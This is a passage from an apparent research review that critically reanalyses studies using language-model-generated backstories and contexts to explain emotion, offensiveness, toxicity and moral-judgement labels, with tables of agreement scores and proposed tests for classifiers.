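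The paper does not state a rule for deciding which stories are relevant, and the conclusion depends on that rule. If the selection used the annotators' own labels, it would raise agreement automatically. Suppose we drop three stories per event, all ones on which no two annotators agreed. The same number of matching pairs now comes from 100 stories instead of 130, so P rises from 28% to 36%. Kappa rises from 0.19 to about 0.28, which is above the 0.24 for bare events, although no story has become clearer. The same procedure would raise kappa for the one-prompt stories from 0.15 to about 0.23. The comparison would also be uneven, because the bare events would keep all their difficult cases.

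Selecting the relevant stories is reasonable in principle. A developer would show users only two or three believable stories, so agreement across all thirteen understates the agreement a good display could achieve. But relevance must be judged without seeing the labels. A separate group could rate in advance how well each emotion could fit each event, or one group of annotators could select the stories and another could label them. Without such a check, it is safer to rely on the full results, which suggest that backstories slightly reduced agreement or, since there were only ten events, left it about the same.

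### Which emotions readers recognised

Readers can agree on an emotion other than the intended one, so the table shows how often they chose the intended emotion. Each row covers ten stories and 30 labels. The last column gives the most frequent other labels for the revised stories.

| Intended emotion | Chosen, one-prompt stories | Chosen, revised stories | Most frequent other labels, revised stories |
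|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 7 | 15 | Fear, surprise, no emotion (3 each) |
| Fear | 9 | 12 | Anger, surprise (4 each) |
| Shame | 7 | 11 | No emotion (6) |
| Pride | 9 | 10 | Relief (7) |
| Disgust | 2 | 6 | No emotion (6) |
| Guilt | 4 | 6 | Relief, sadness, no emotion (4 each) |
| Relief | 4 | 6 | No emotion (6) |
| Surprise | 6 | 6 | Sadness (7) |
| Anger | 10 | 5 | Sadness (11) |
| No emotion | 6 | 5 | Relief (8) |
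| Joy | 4 | 2 | Pride, relief (7 each) |
| Trust | 2 | 2 | Relief (9) |
| Boredom | 3 | 0 | Sadness, no emotion (8 each) |
| Total out of 390 | 73 | 86 | |

With the revised stories, annotators chose the intended emotion 86 times out of 390, or 22%. Chance would give 30, or 8%, so the stories influenced the annotators' choices, but only weakly. With the one-prompt stories, annotators chose the intended emotion 19% of the time. The difference of 13 labels could easily be noise.

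Sadness, fear, shame and pride account for 48 of the 86 hits. Their combined hit rate is 40%, compared with 14% for the other nine categories. Schäfer and Klinger write that for most emotions the intended label was the one annotators chose most often. This is true outright for five of the 13 categories, and counting the ties for disgust and relief raises the total to seven, a bare majority.

Workers who read joy stories mostly chose pride or relief, a mild confusion because a coarser set of labels would merge both with joy. Other confusions are more serious. For relief stories, workers chose fear, sadness or anger 12 times and a positive emotion only nine times, as though they were labelling the trouble rather than its end. They chose relief more often for stories about trust (nine times) than for stories about relief (six times). Workers also recorded whether the backstory influenced the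 emotion, and for about a third of the labels they said it did not.

Developers who want to display backstories should test each one on readers first. A story under the heading "anger" that most readers find sad will confuse users about both the text and the label.

### Classifier scores with and without the event

The automatic results look stronger. Schäfer and Klinger gave the model each event with and without its backstory, asked which emotion the person felt at the end, and calculated a probability for each of the 13 labels. The intended emotion's mean probability was 0.08 for the events alone, 0.24 with one-prompt backstories, 0.19 with planned ones and 0.27 with revised ones.

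The average of 0.08 follows from the design, because each event appears once with every emotion and the 13 probabilities for an event add up to 1, so the average has to be 1/13. The rise to 0.27 is a real effect, but the probabilities vary widely. Their standard deviation is 0.38, close to the largest possible with that mean, so the model must have given the intended emotion a probability near 1 for some stories and near 0 for many others.

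Schäfer and Klinger also had the model classify the revised backstories without the event. This is a context-only test:

| Intended emotion | Event alone | Backstory alone | Backstory and event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Joy | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| No emotion | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Sadness | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fear | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
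| Pride | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On average, the backstory scores as high without the event as with it. For fear, the probability is 0.53 after the four opening sentences and drops to 0.28 when the event follows, although the instructions required the event alone to trigger the emotion. The six categories missing from the table (anger, boredom, disgust, guilt, shame and trust) also fall. Only relief, surprise, joy and no emotion rise, the four that the model already favoured for the bare events. Often, then, the backstory alone conveys the intended emotion, and adding the event shifts the score back towards the event's ordinary reading.

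Relief is the best example of a story and an event working together. In one relief story, the narrator has an urgent work assignment when a roommate throws a party, and the music gets so loud that the narrator cannot concentrate. Then somebody knocks over the Bluetooth speaker and the music stops. The noise is unpleasant, and the silence is welcome only because of the noise, so neither part produces relief alone. Schäfer and Klinger also defend backstories that carry most of the feeling, arguing that some complex emotions need them. That may be true of fiction, but a story shown to explain a text's label explains very little about that label if the story would receive the same label without the text.

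The probability of joy falls from 0.33 for the bare events to 0.27 when stories meant to evoke joy are added. Schäfer and Klinger conclude that joy does not need the additional context, but the drop suggests that the context slightly harms it.

The same Llama model wrote the stories and assigned these probabilities. Schäfer and Klinger list this as a limitation, since the scores may only reflect how the model itself portrays each emotion. They also note that nobody has validated the model for classifying emotions in context. Its scores correlated less closely with human labels for stories (rank correlation 0.37) than for bare events (0.47).

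The annotators and the classifier differ most clearly over relief. The abstract names relief and sadness as the emotions that benefit most from backstories. The annotators' judgments support this for sadness, but they recognised relief in only six of 30 cases. The classifier chose relief as the top label for 3,939 of the 13,000 revised stories, although only 1,000 were meant to evoke it. Its probability of 0.61 for relief stories therefore partly reflects a general tendency to choose that label.

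Schäfer and Klinger measured how uncertain the model was about each bare event, using the entropy of its 13 probabilities, and compared this with the coherence of the event's stories. Stories tended to be less coherent when the model was more uncertain about the event, but the correlation was weak (−0.13 for revised stories) and explained less than 2% of the variation in coherence. If anything, backstories are slightly harder to write for the texts where users need them most.

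### German stories and appraisals

In *Localization of English Affective Narrative Generation to German*, Schäfer, Weber and Klinger (2025) repeated the procedure in German, using a newer Llama model to generate four sets of 1,000 events. For the first set, they added "in German" to the English prompt and kept the English occasions and objects. They translated the occasions and objects for the second set and replaced them with newly generated German ones for the third. For the fourth set, they also translated the prompt. Three annotators rated the naturalness of 25 events from each set, and the second and third sets scored highest, at 4.52 out of 5.

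The model then wrote backstories for the third and fourth sets. In one event, a camping chair tips over. In the guilt story, the narrator is setting up the chair for a grandfather when the phone rings, and rushes without securing it. In the joy story, the chair reminds the narrator of a failed trip with friends, and the narrator has long wanted to throw it away.

Planning and revising helped less than they did for the English stories. With English prompts, coherence rose from 0.75 for one-prompt stories to 0.79 for revised ones. With German prompts, it rose from 0.79 to 0.80. The mean probability of the intended emotion was 0.18 for all three methods with English prompts. With German prompts, it was 0.09 for one-prompt stories, 0.12 for planned ones and 0.14 for revised ones. All these probabilities are well below the 0.27 for the revised English stories, and 0.09 is hardly above chance.

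This study used a separate, smaller model trained on German text for the analysis, which partly removes the problem of one model judging its own stories. The lower scores might mean that the English results were partly due to that problem. But the researchers changed the language and the models together, so the scores might equally mean that the German stories are worse or that the smaller model is a poorer judge. In the figures from Schäfer, Weber and Klinger, joy falls from 0.37 for the bare events to between 0.29 and 0.34 with stories from English prompts, and from 0.51 to between 0.39 and 0.46 with stories from German prompts, although they count joy among the emotions that backstories strengthen. No one has labelled the emotions in the German stories by hand, so their effect on readers is unknown.

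*Appraisal Trajectories in Narratives Reveal Distinct Patterns of Emotion Evocation* by Schäfer, Wagner and Klinger (2026) examines how a backstory changes the emotion. An appraisal is a person's judgement of an event, such as whether it was pleasant, sudden or their own responsibility. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise from such judgements. The researchers used a Llama model to score 21 appraisals from 1 to 5 after each sentence of 13,000 English stories.

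The average scores follow four patterns: rising, falling, falling then rising, and rising then falling. Pleasantness rises steadily through the joy stories, but in the relief stories it dips before it recovers. The narrator's responsibility falls in the anger stories and rises in the trust stories, but both end at about the same level, so a single score at the end would not show the difference.

When backstories are shown to a user, the appraisals suggest which facts separate the readings. If guilt depends on whether the speaker was responsible for the loudspeaker, the user could try to find out who set it up. But the appraisals describe only what the stories contain, as rated by one model in a single run, and no human checked the ratings for these stories. On a separate set of human-labelled events, the model's typical error was about 1.5 points, which is large on a five-point scale.

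The researchers also had the model score the stories with the intended emotion revealed. Most scores hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that the text alone contains enough cues. The clearest exception was the score for whether the event clashed with the narrator's standards, which rose by 1.0 for anger, 1.1 for guilt and 1.4 for shame. Either the model filled in a stereotype once it was given the emotion, or these stories leave the moral side of the event rather unclear.

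### Generated contexts as training data

Earlier work used generated context to repair datasets. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (Yang, Kommineni et al., 2023) started from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Many of the comments are too short to justify their labels. For example, annotators had marked "Wow!!!" as excitement and surprise, though it could just as well express amusement, anger or several other emotions.

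Yang and colleagues call a context appropriate if it is both faithful and unambiguous. Let I be the set of interpretations that a given audience would consider for the original text, and I′ the set for the text with the added context. The context is faithful if I′ is a subset of I, meaning that it adds no new interpretations. (This differs from faithfulness to the causes of a classifier's output.) It is unambiguous if every interpretation in I′ leads to the same emotion labels.

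Their example is the comment "Noooo not the booze". A continuation in which the writer would prefer something non-alcoholic meets both conditions, because it picks out one ordinary interpretation with a neutral label. A continuation in which the writer is "just a little teapot" is not faithful, since no reader of the original would think of a teapot. Yang and colleagues concede that nobody can measure these sets directly, so they used the definition to guide their prompts but could not use it as a test.

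The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as a Reddit user who adds one or two sentences to the end of a post. The added text had to convey only the emotions that annotators had already chosen, without using any of the 27 emotion words. They first checked whether each post already conveyed its emotion well, to identify posts that needed no addition. Crowd workers then judged how well the labels fitted the posts, and the researchers trained classifiers on the original and extended posts and tested them on other datasets. The extended posts did better in both evaluations.

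That result shows that a language model can make a text fit a label, which is also the danger of generating context label by label. The models wrote context only for the existing labels, so a mistaken label would get supporting context just as a correct one would. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the faithfulness condition loose because some labels in the dataset lie outside any reasonable interpretation of the comment. Their procedure leaves one clear reading per text, which is enough for their goal of better training data, but it removes the other readings that a display of uncertainty needs.

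Shvets (2025), in *Emo Pillars*, criticises the limited vocabulary of these additions, in which the same three words recur in 20–30% of the cases for an emotion. A classifier could learn those words and ignore the rest. For more variety, Shvets took the plots of 2,000 films, books and television shows and had the language model Mistral-7B write remarks the characters might make, each with a main emotion. The model then added secondary emotions and scored each from 0 to 1 for how strongly the remark expressed it.

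For about a third of the remarks, the model also wrote the situation that led up to them. This context had to end just before the character spoke and leave out any feelings, and a cleaning step removed emotional phrases that slipped through. The model then made the remark less explicit, so that a reader would need the context. "I'm really scared right now" became "I'm not sure what to do", and a pilot's remark about wanting to get the plane down "safely" became one about needing to land it. The final dataset has 300,000 examples without context and 100,000 with context.

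Shvets checked how much emotion remained in the remarks by classifying them without their contexts. A classifier trained on the original remarks reached an F1 score of 0.81 on them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. The best score on the toned-down remarks was 0.69, so much of the emotion could still be inferred from them. Classifiers trained on the data without context and then on GoEmotions reached 0.55 on GoEmotions, while the best earlier classifier reached 0.52.

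Shvets removes feelings from the context and leaves some in the text, so that the label depends on both. Schäfer and Klinger leave the event unchanged, and in many of the Emotional BackStories the feeling comes from the story instead. Removing emotional phrases from the context is worth copying in an explanation, since the context is then less likely to produce the label on its own. Toning down the text is not an option, because a user needs an explanation of the words that somebody wrote.

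### Agreement and the value of an explanation

High agreement on a story shows that readers interpret it in the same way, which is necessary if the story is to illustrate a single reading. But a set of backstories should also lead readers to different labels. If everyone found all 13 loudspeaker stories sad, agreement would be perfect, but the stories would reveal no alternatives. Readers should therefore agree on each story but label different stories differently. The revised stories show this pattern weakly for sadness, fear, shame and pride.

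Agreement cannot show whether the text contributed to the label, because a story that determines the label by itself would also produce a high kappa, and the user would learn nothing about the text from it. Schäfer and Klinger ran the context-only test on their classifier but not on people. If another group of workers had labelled the four opening sentences alone, comparing their labels with the original ones could have shown whether the original annotators were interpreting the loudspeaker or just the friend, the deadline and the skipped checks.

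More agreement is not always an improvement. When readers disagree about a text, a faithful context leaves them divided, and a story that makes them agree has probably done so by adding something that was not in dispute. Agreement also does not show that readers are right, because the generated events have no real author whose feelings could be used to check their answers.

Real facts about an author can also fail to help. *Less Is More?* (2026) compares annotators who saw only an ambiguous text with annotators who also received demographic information about its author. The information reduced disagreement only where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative. Annotators were also better at identifying the correct emotion when it matched gender stereotypes. These results do not transfer directly to backstories, whose details are invented and more specific than demographic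 facts. They do suggest that the many details in a backstory can shift readers' answers by activating expectations about a kind of person.

The annotation task also differs from what a user of the proposed display would do. Each worker read one story that ended with the event, and everything in the story counted as part of the author's account. A user would have to compare several stories and decide how likely each one is, and the workers did neither.

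## Annotation studies of offence, conflict and moral judgement

"Thats a good girl" is praise when a parent says it to a daughter, but demeaning when a male boss says it to a female employee. Generated contexts can illustrate such differences too, but the labels here are social judgements, such as whether a remark is offensive or an act acceptable. People who know all the facts can still disagree about such labels, so a context may resolve less disagreement than it seems to. Most of these studies use only two contexts with opposite labels, a simpler design than the one with thirteen emotions.

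### The same words in offensive and harmless contexts

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 statements for *COBRA Frames* from a website where people report microaggressions, everyday remarks that slight someone as a member of a group. They wrote 50 examples by hand, each with a statement, an offensive context and a harmless one. GPT-3.5 then wrote both kinds of context for each collected statement, with five of the examples in each prompt. A context consists of a situation, a speaker and a listener, each described in a few words. "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" is harmless from a caller on the phone but offensive from a male manager to a female subordinate in a meeting. These contexts are contextual counterfactuals but not backstories, because they don't include what happened before the remark.

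GPT-3.5 failed to write a harmless context for 18 statements, which left 982. Annotators rated how offensive each statement was in each context, and chose the context that made it worse. Zhou and colleagues kept only the 344 statement-context pairs on which all three annotators agreed for their experiments. These pairs cover 172 statements (18% of the 982), each with one offensive and one harmless context. Agreement on the task was high (a kappa of 0.73), so many of the discarded contexts probably failed to reverse the offence. The 344 pairs show that context can reverse the judgement of some statements, but not how often it does, because Zhou and colleagues selected statements for which it did. The annotators had also passed a test on the researchers' categories, so they may have agreed more than ordinary readers would.

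The workplace was the setting for 28% of the contexts that annotators found more offensive and 6% of those they found less offensive. Family settings made up 3% and 11%, respectively. A reader might therefore guess the label from "male boss, female employee" without seeing the remark. Zhou and colleagues tested a model without the contexts but did not test one with only the contexts.

They also asked whether models judged the 344 pairs as people did. They trained their own model, CHARM, on explanations written by GPT-3.5. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the pairs are harmless.

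| Model | Accuracy | Offensive pairs recognised | Harmless pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "offensive" | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 99.4% | 11% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters | 66.5% | 98.8% | 34% |
| The same, without contexts | 50.0% | 72.3% | 28% |
| CHARM, 11 billion parameters | 71.4% | 96.5% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 recognised only 11% of these pairs as harmless, even though it had written the harmless contexts itself. In one example, a professor tells a student in class "Wow! You're so articulate!!", and the model inferred a slight against people of colour, although the context does not mention race. A model can evidently write a context to fit a label and then not assign that label when it reads the pair.

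Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, generated conversations instead of short descriptions. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. GPT-4o wrote a comment before each post and a reply after it, once for a harmful context and once for a benign one. After they removed low-quality contexts, 4,302 pairs of a post and a context remained. For the post "All asians love kung fu movies," the comment before it asks how true this claim is, and the reply calls the films amazing.

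Six of the 828 annotators rated each post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and three of those six belonged to the group the post was about. With context, annotators tended to rate posts about Muslims, women and Black people as more toxic, and posts about the other five groups as less toxic. These results combine harmful and benign contexts, so they confirm that context affects toxicity ratings but not that each context had its intended effect.

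Group members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. Adding invented comments as context reduced the disagreement over posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. If the two sides had disagreed only because they lacked facts, the shared context should have brought them closer. Much of the uncertainty therefore probably came from readers judging the posts differently, unless the invented comments gave them something new to disagree about.

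Existing models matched group members' labels less well when posts had context. GPT-4o matched the labels on 67.9% of the whole test set but on 64.2% of the posts with context. The figures for OpenAI's moderation service were 63.6% and 61.1%. A smaller model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on their data did better, at 75.2% and 74.5%.

### Backstories for simulated quarrels

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) measured how much backstories change people's judgement of a conversation. For example, a mother who tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me," may be tenderly expressing grief or trying to control her, depending on the backstory. Real quarrels between people who are close are private, so the researchers had GPT-4 simulate 5,772 conversations between friends, partners or relatives. Most of the work concerns conflicts, into which GPT-4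 inserted harmful kinds of speech such as demands and moral condemnation. GPT-4 then wrote two backstories for each conversation, one that made a chosen character's behaviour easier to understand and one that made the same character look worse.

The main test used 120 conversations and 91 crowd workers, 36 of whom saw only favourable backstories and 55 only unfavourable ones. Two workers rated each conversation with each backstory, which gave 480 sets of ratings. In 87.8% of cases they agreed that the material was believable, and Shen and colleagues restricted their analysis to believable cases.

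The table gives the effect of an unfavourable backstory compared with a favourable one. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts d into the chance that a random reader from one group gives a higher rating than a random reader from the other, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% means no effect.

| Judgement | Cohen's d | Chance of a rating in the expected direction |
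|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the character | −0.92 | 74% |
| Good intentions towards the other person | −0.65 | 68% |
| Understandable way of communicating | −0.61 | 67% |
| Problematic communicator overall | 0.55 | 65% |
| Single turn is problematic | 0.23 | 56% |

The backstory affected sympathy most and ratings of the words themselves least. It made only a small difference to ratings of single turns, the task closest to what a text classifier does. Readers may have formed their view of the character before the conversation began, since GPT-4 was instructed to portray that character favourably or unfavourably. Asking some workers about the character after they had read only the backstory would have tested this.

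Every worker also saw some backstory, so the results cannot show whether the favourable stories improved people's opinions or the unfavourable ones damaged them. The difference in ratings between two opposite stories is probably larger than the effect of adding one of them to a bare text. The workers rated about five conversations each on average, but the statistical tests treated the ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The effect on sympathy is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

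Shen and colleagues argue that sympathy explains part of the change. Favourable backstories were associated with more sympathy (path coefficient 0.31), and more sympathy with lower ratings for problematic communication (−0.46). But workers gave both ratings in the same session, so some may have felt sympathy because they found the words mild.

Annotators agreed moderately about which turns were problematic. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44 with unfavourable backstories and 0.34 with favourable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that a quarrel in a supposedly good relationship is harder to interpret, so a favourable backstory may leave readers more divided than an unfavourable one.

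The researchers then had three language models predict how problematic the workers had rated a turn on a four-point scale. The models received the turn alone, the turn with its conversation, or the turn with both its conversation and the backstory. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model and backstory | Turn only | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, favourable | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
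| GPT-4o, unfavourable | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4, favourable | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4, unfavourable | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, favourable | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unfavourable | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

The conversation helped every model, but favourable backstories brought no significant improvement. Unfavourable ones helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama and Gemini much worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that these two models may have taken the backstory as an excuse for harmful speech, but their error analysis suggests the opposite. With unfavourable backstories, Llama rated turns 0.25 points more problematic than people did, and Gemini 0.10 points. The models seem to have let the character's bad reputation affect their rating of every sentence, whereas people mostly judged the sentences separately from the reputation.

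A second task was to predict whether a turn would make the listener feel better, worse or the same. Unfavourable backstories helped GPT-4o and Llama but cut Gemini's score from 60.6 to 48.3. When the backstory was favourable, all three models overestimated how good the listener would feel. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. These results mean that a backstory can change a classifier's score much more than it would change a reader's judgement, so a developer should not display that score as the reader's likely view.

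### Contexts that change a moral judgement

Offering someone coffee is polite if the person is a colleague and irresponsible if it is a toddler. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to ask for the missing fact, in this case "Who did you offer it to?" They built on Delphi, an earlier model that judges a described act as bad, OK or good and gives a probability for each. For every question that the system proposes in training, another model invents two answers, one that strengthens the usual judgement and one that weakens it. Delphi judges the act with each answer, and the question earns a reward for the difference between the two judgements:

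r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = H((P_w + P_s) / 2) − (H(P_w) + H(P_s)) / 2

P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities with the weakening and the strengthening answer, H is entropy, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The reward equals the missing-context uncertainty for two contexts of equal weight. If there are only two labels, and the probability of "acceptable" is 0.9 for the colleague and 0.1 for the toddler, the reward is 0.53 bits. The answers to "When did you offer it?" might lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 for "acceptable", which would give a reward of less than 0.01 bits.

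Weighting the invented answers equally ignores that some are unlikely, such as coffee being served to toddlers. Generating one story per label has the same problem. But a person can answer the question instead, which makes the invented answers unnecessary.

Annotators checked whether the reward led to the intended kind of question, where one answer would support their judgement and another would reverse it. They could think of both kinds of answer for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, 37% of simple "why" questions and 34% of questions from the same system without the reward. Another method generated many questions and picked the one with the greatest divergence. The answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgement more often than the answers to ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%), but annotators could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. The contexts that most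 affect a model's judgement are therefore not always the ones that matter most to people.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, generated the contexts themselves and added a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". GPT-3 generated the first contexts, and a separate model trained on human ratings filtered out the bad ones. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the remaining contexts, used it to generate new ones, and trained it again on the best of these. To keep the contexts varied, they discarded any that meant the same as another. The final collection has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 everyday actions.

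After strict filtering, people judged 85.9% of a sample of these contexts valid. For the final model's first attempts at new actions, the rate was 71%. The published scores imply that about 41% of these attempts changed the acceptability of the action significantly and 30% only slightly. Some failed contexts were trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others were far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes, or had the opposite of the intended effect.

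The contexts also reflected assumptions about countries. Rao and colleagues asked the model for a context that would make a lack of free speech in a named country less acceptable. Its first suggestion for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States was a workplace setting. It gave different answers for China, India and Russia, which might imply different concerns about human rights. A user could mistake such an assumption for a fact about a text's author.

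More recent work measures people's judgements of each context instead of relying on the label in the prompt. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and manual rewriting to produce 50 versions of each of six actions, including stealing and euthanasia. They asked 101 people to respond to these with blame, support or neither. A program then grouped the versions of each action by their distributions of judgements, adding a version to an existing group if its distribution was close enough and starting a new group otherwise.

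In one version, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards the barn late at night. Of those who judged it, 59% supported the farmer, 18% blamed the farmer and the rest were neutral. The entropy is 1.38 bits out of a possible 1.58, so much uncertainty remains even with the situation specified. More detail, such as whether the stranger had a weapon, might remove some of it. But these distributions still show how divided people are under each context, which a story written to fit "blame" cannot show.

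Morlat and colleagues then had a language model list the features that versions in a group share, and used these to predict the majority judgement. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when a language model judged the versions directly. The features need checking, though, because those for the farmer's case include "Armed attacker", and nothing in the sentence indicates that the stranger is armed.

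People and models also respond to different kinds of context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. One variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and another replaces strangers with family or friends. The researchers tested 22 models on all the dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them, and no participant saw two versions of the same dilemma.

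People became 12.2 percentage points more likely to break the rule when it would help someone close to them, 10.5 points more likely when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points more likely when the benefits were explicit. Most models' answers shifted most when the benefits were explicit. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift its answers on the same variations. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts matched theirs more closely than those of many models with higher agreement.

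The effect of vivid suffering is a warning for anyone who writes backstories, because details such as "terrified screams" added emotion but hardly any information. The researchers had told GPT-4o to keep the outcomes and the number of people the same. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models. Adding a narrator's positive emotion raised the models' ratings of an act by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a negative one lowered them by up to 1.15 points, even though the emotion was not directly tied to the act.

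Models can also miss a fact that changes people's moral judgements. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people approved of someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves, with an average rating of 2.56. When the researchers changed "things for themselves" to "food for their children", people's average rating fell to −0.32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. If such a model chose the contexts for a display, it could leave out a fact that would change a reader's mind.

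### Whether a context exists for every reading

Trusca and Allein's method steers the toxicity of generated interpretations without describing any situation. It adds λ times each candidate word's toxicity to that word's score if the text so far is less toxic than the original sentence, and subtracts that amount if the text is more toxic. The correction is weaker for more toxic sentences because people's interpretations of them vary more. It is set by λ = 1 / (100 × toxicity of the sentence), which gives 0.25 for a sentence with a toxicity of 0.04 and 0.02 for one with a toxicity of 0.47.

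One Reddit sentence calls young people "idealistic do-gooders" and older people "world destroyers". Its toxicity is 0.47, and the method produced one reading at 0.53 and another at 0.19. The milder reading is that the two generations live completely differently, which leaves out the accusation. When Trusca and Allein set the target to 0.2, both readings came out mild, so a developer can make a hostile sentence appear harmless by changing the target.

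On the test data, the method produced readings closer in meaning to human interpretations than the same models produced without it. The correlation between the toxicity of the generated readings and that of the human interpretations rose only from 0.41 to 0.43 for Llama and from 0.38 to 0.44 for T5, far less than the reported variation between runs. Even these gains could partly reflect the classifier's errors, because the same classifier guided the choice of words and measured the toxicity.

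Olsen and Padó looked for contexts in which even nonsensical sentences would make sense. In 73% of cases with one model and 76% with the other, a context raised the rating of how much sense a sentence made. Neither model helped with some sentences, such as "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall." Contexts also tended to lower the ratings of sentences that already made perfect sense. An explanation can therefore make a clear text seem less clear, perhaps because readers start looking for a difficulty that isn't there.

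Olsen and Padó sorted the 400 contexts by how they made the sentence work. Some contexts fell into more than one group. A specific setting, such as a corporate event or a music studio, appeared in 171 contexts, while 78 relied on fantasy, 55 treated the sentence as figurative, and 39 described the situation as humorous. In 24 cases the model presented the sentence as jargon. For example, it presented "Small bush wins no more" as a poker colloquialism, but Olsen and Padó found no trace of it online. A user could tell that a fantasy was invented, but not that a claim about poker slang was false.

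Whether every reading has a context that supports it depends on what the context may contain. GPT-3.5 found a context that made the remark harmless for 98% of the microaggressions, but annotators unanimously accepted the reversal for far fewer. Rao and colleagues doubt that any reasonable context could justify genocide, and they left such acts out. If the context may involve fiction, almost every reading can be supported. "You are a waste of oxygen", like any other insult, is harmless if two actors are rehearsing a play.

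As with the nonsensical sentences, finding such a context shows at most that its weight is above zero. A developer can screen out uninformative contexts by attaching each one to several unrelated texts. If "they are rehearsing a play" makes all the texts harmless, the developer learns nothing from it about any particular text. The parent-and-daughter context passes this test because it would make "Thats a good girl" harmless but not "You are a waste of oxygen".

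How hard it is to find a context may be more informative than whether one exists. Olsen and Padó also asked annotators how easily they could think of a context for each bare sentence, and the answers correlated highly with how much sense the sentence made to them. A developer could ask people to write a harmless situation for a flagged comment and record how many succeed. The result would still only measure how easily people can imagine such a situation, and a familiar excuse can come to mind easily without being true.

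The instructions in *CLUE* (2026), a project on inferring social context from conversations, offer a stricter rule for real messages. Conclusions about a relationship must rest on evidence in the conversation, not on stereotypes. If a label requires an unsupported premise, the reviewer must flag the conflict instead of inventing the premise. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) proposes a similar rule for classifiers, which should express uncertainty, abstain or pass the case to a person when the evidence is insufficient. Under these rules, an explanation of a comment with no thread and no known author would not invent a friendship but would state that the relationship is unknown.

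## Tests on classifiers: whether the context changes the output and reflects the model's reasons

A developer can test how a context affects a classifier by running the classifier on four inputs: the text alone, the context alone, the text with the context, and the text with a context written for another label. For the message "You people never change", a hostile context could be that someone is replying to a post about an ethnic group, and a friendly context could be that old friends are talking at a reunion. The table gives invented toxicity scores for four classifiers that all score the message alone at 0.45.

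| What the classifier does | Text alone | Hostile context alone | Text with hostile context | Text with friendly context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines text and context | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Follows the context, whatever the text | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ignores the context | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reacts to any added text | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In each row, the score for the text with the hostile context minus the score for that context alone shows how much the text contributes. The difference between the last two columns shows how much the choice of context contributes. Only the classifier that combines text and context has large values for both differences (0.75 and 0.80).

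When a classifier follows the context regardless of the text, the first difference is zero. It can even be negative, as with the fear backstories, which scored higher for fear without the event than with it. When a classifier ignores the context, there is no support for presenting the story as relevant to its decision, however plausible people find the story. The last row shows why the test needs a context for another label. A developer who tried only the friendly context would see the score fall from 0.45 to 0.20 and attribute the drop to the friendship, although the hostile context lowers the score just as much.

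In the context-only test, a language model given a story and told to label "the message" may treat the story as the message, so it is safer to add a neutral message such as "See you on Thursday". The test provides little information about a harmless context, because a toxicity classifier gives a low score to almost any neutral text. For a harmless context, such as the play rehearsal, the developer should attach the context to unrelated texts, such as a death threat.

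The results also depend on the type of classifier. A classifier trained on isolated comments has no separate input for context, so it processes the story and the message as one long comment. An insult in the story can then raise the score even if the message's author was the person insulted. A language model can be instructed to label only the message, using the story as context, but it may not do so.

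### Real context and toxicity labels

Research on real conversations suggests how large an effect to expect. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The label differed for 13 comments (5.2%): nine were labeled toxic only with the context and four only without it. The true effect may be smaller, because only three workers per group judged each comment, and two such groups would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing.

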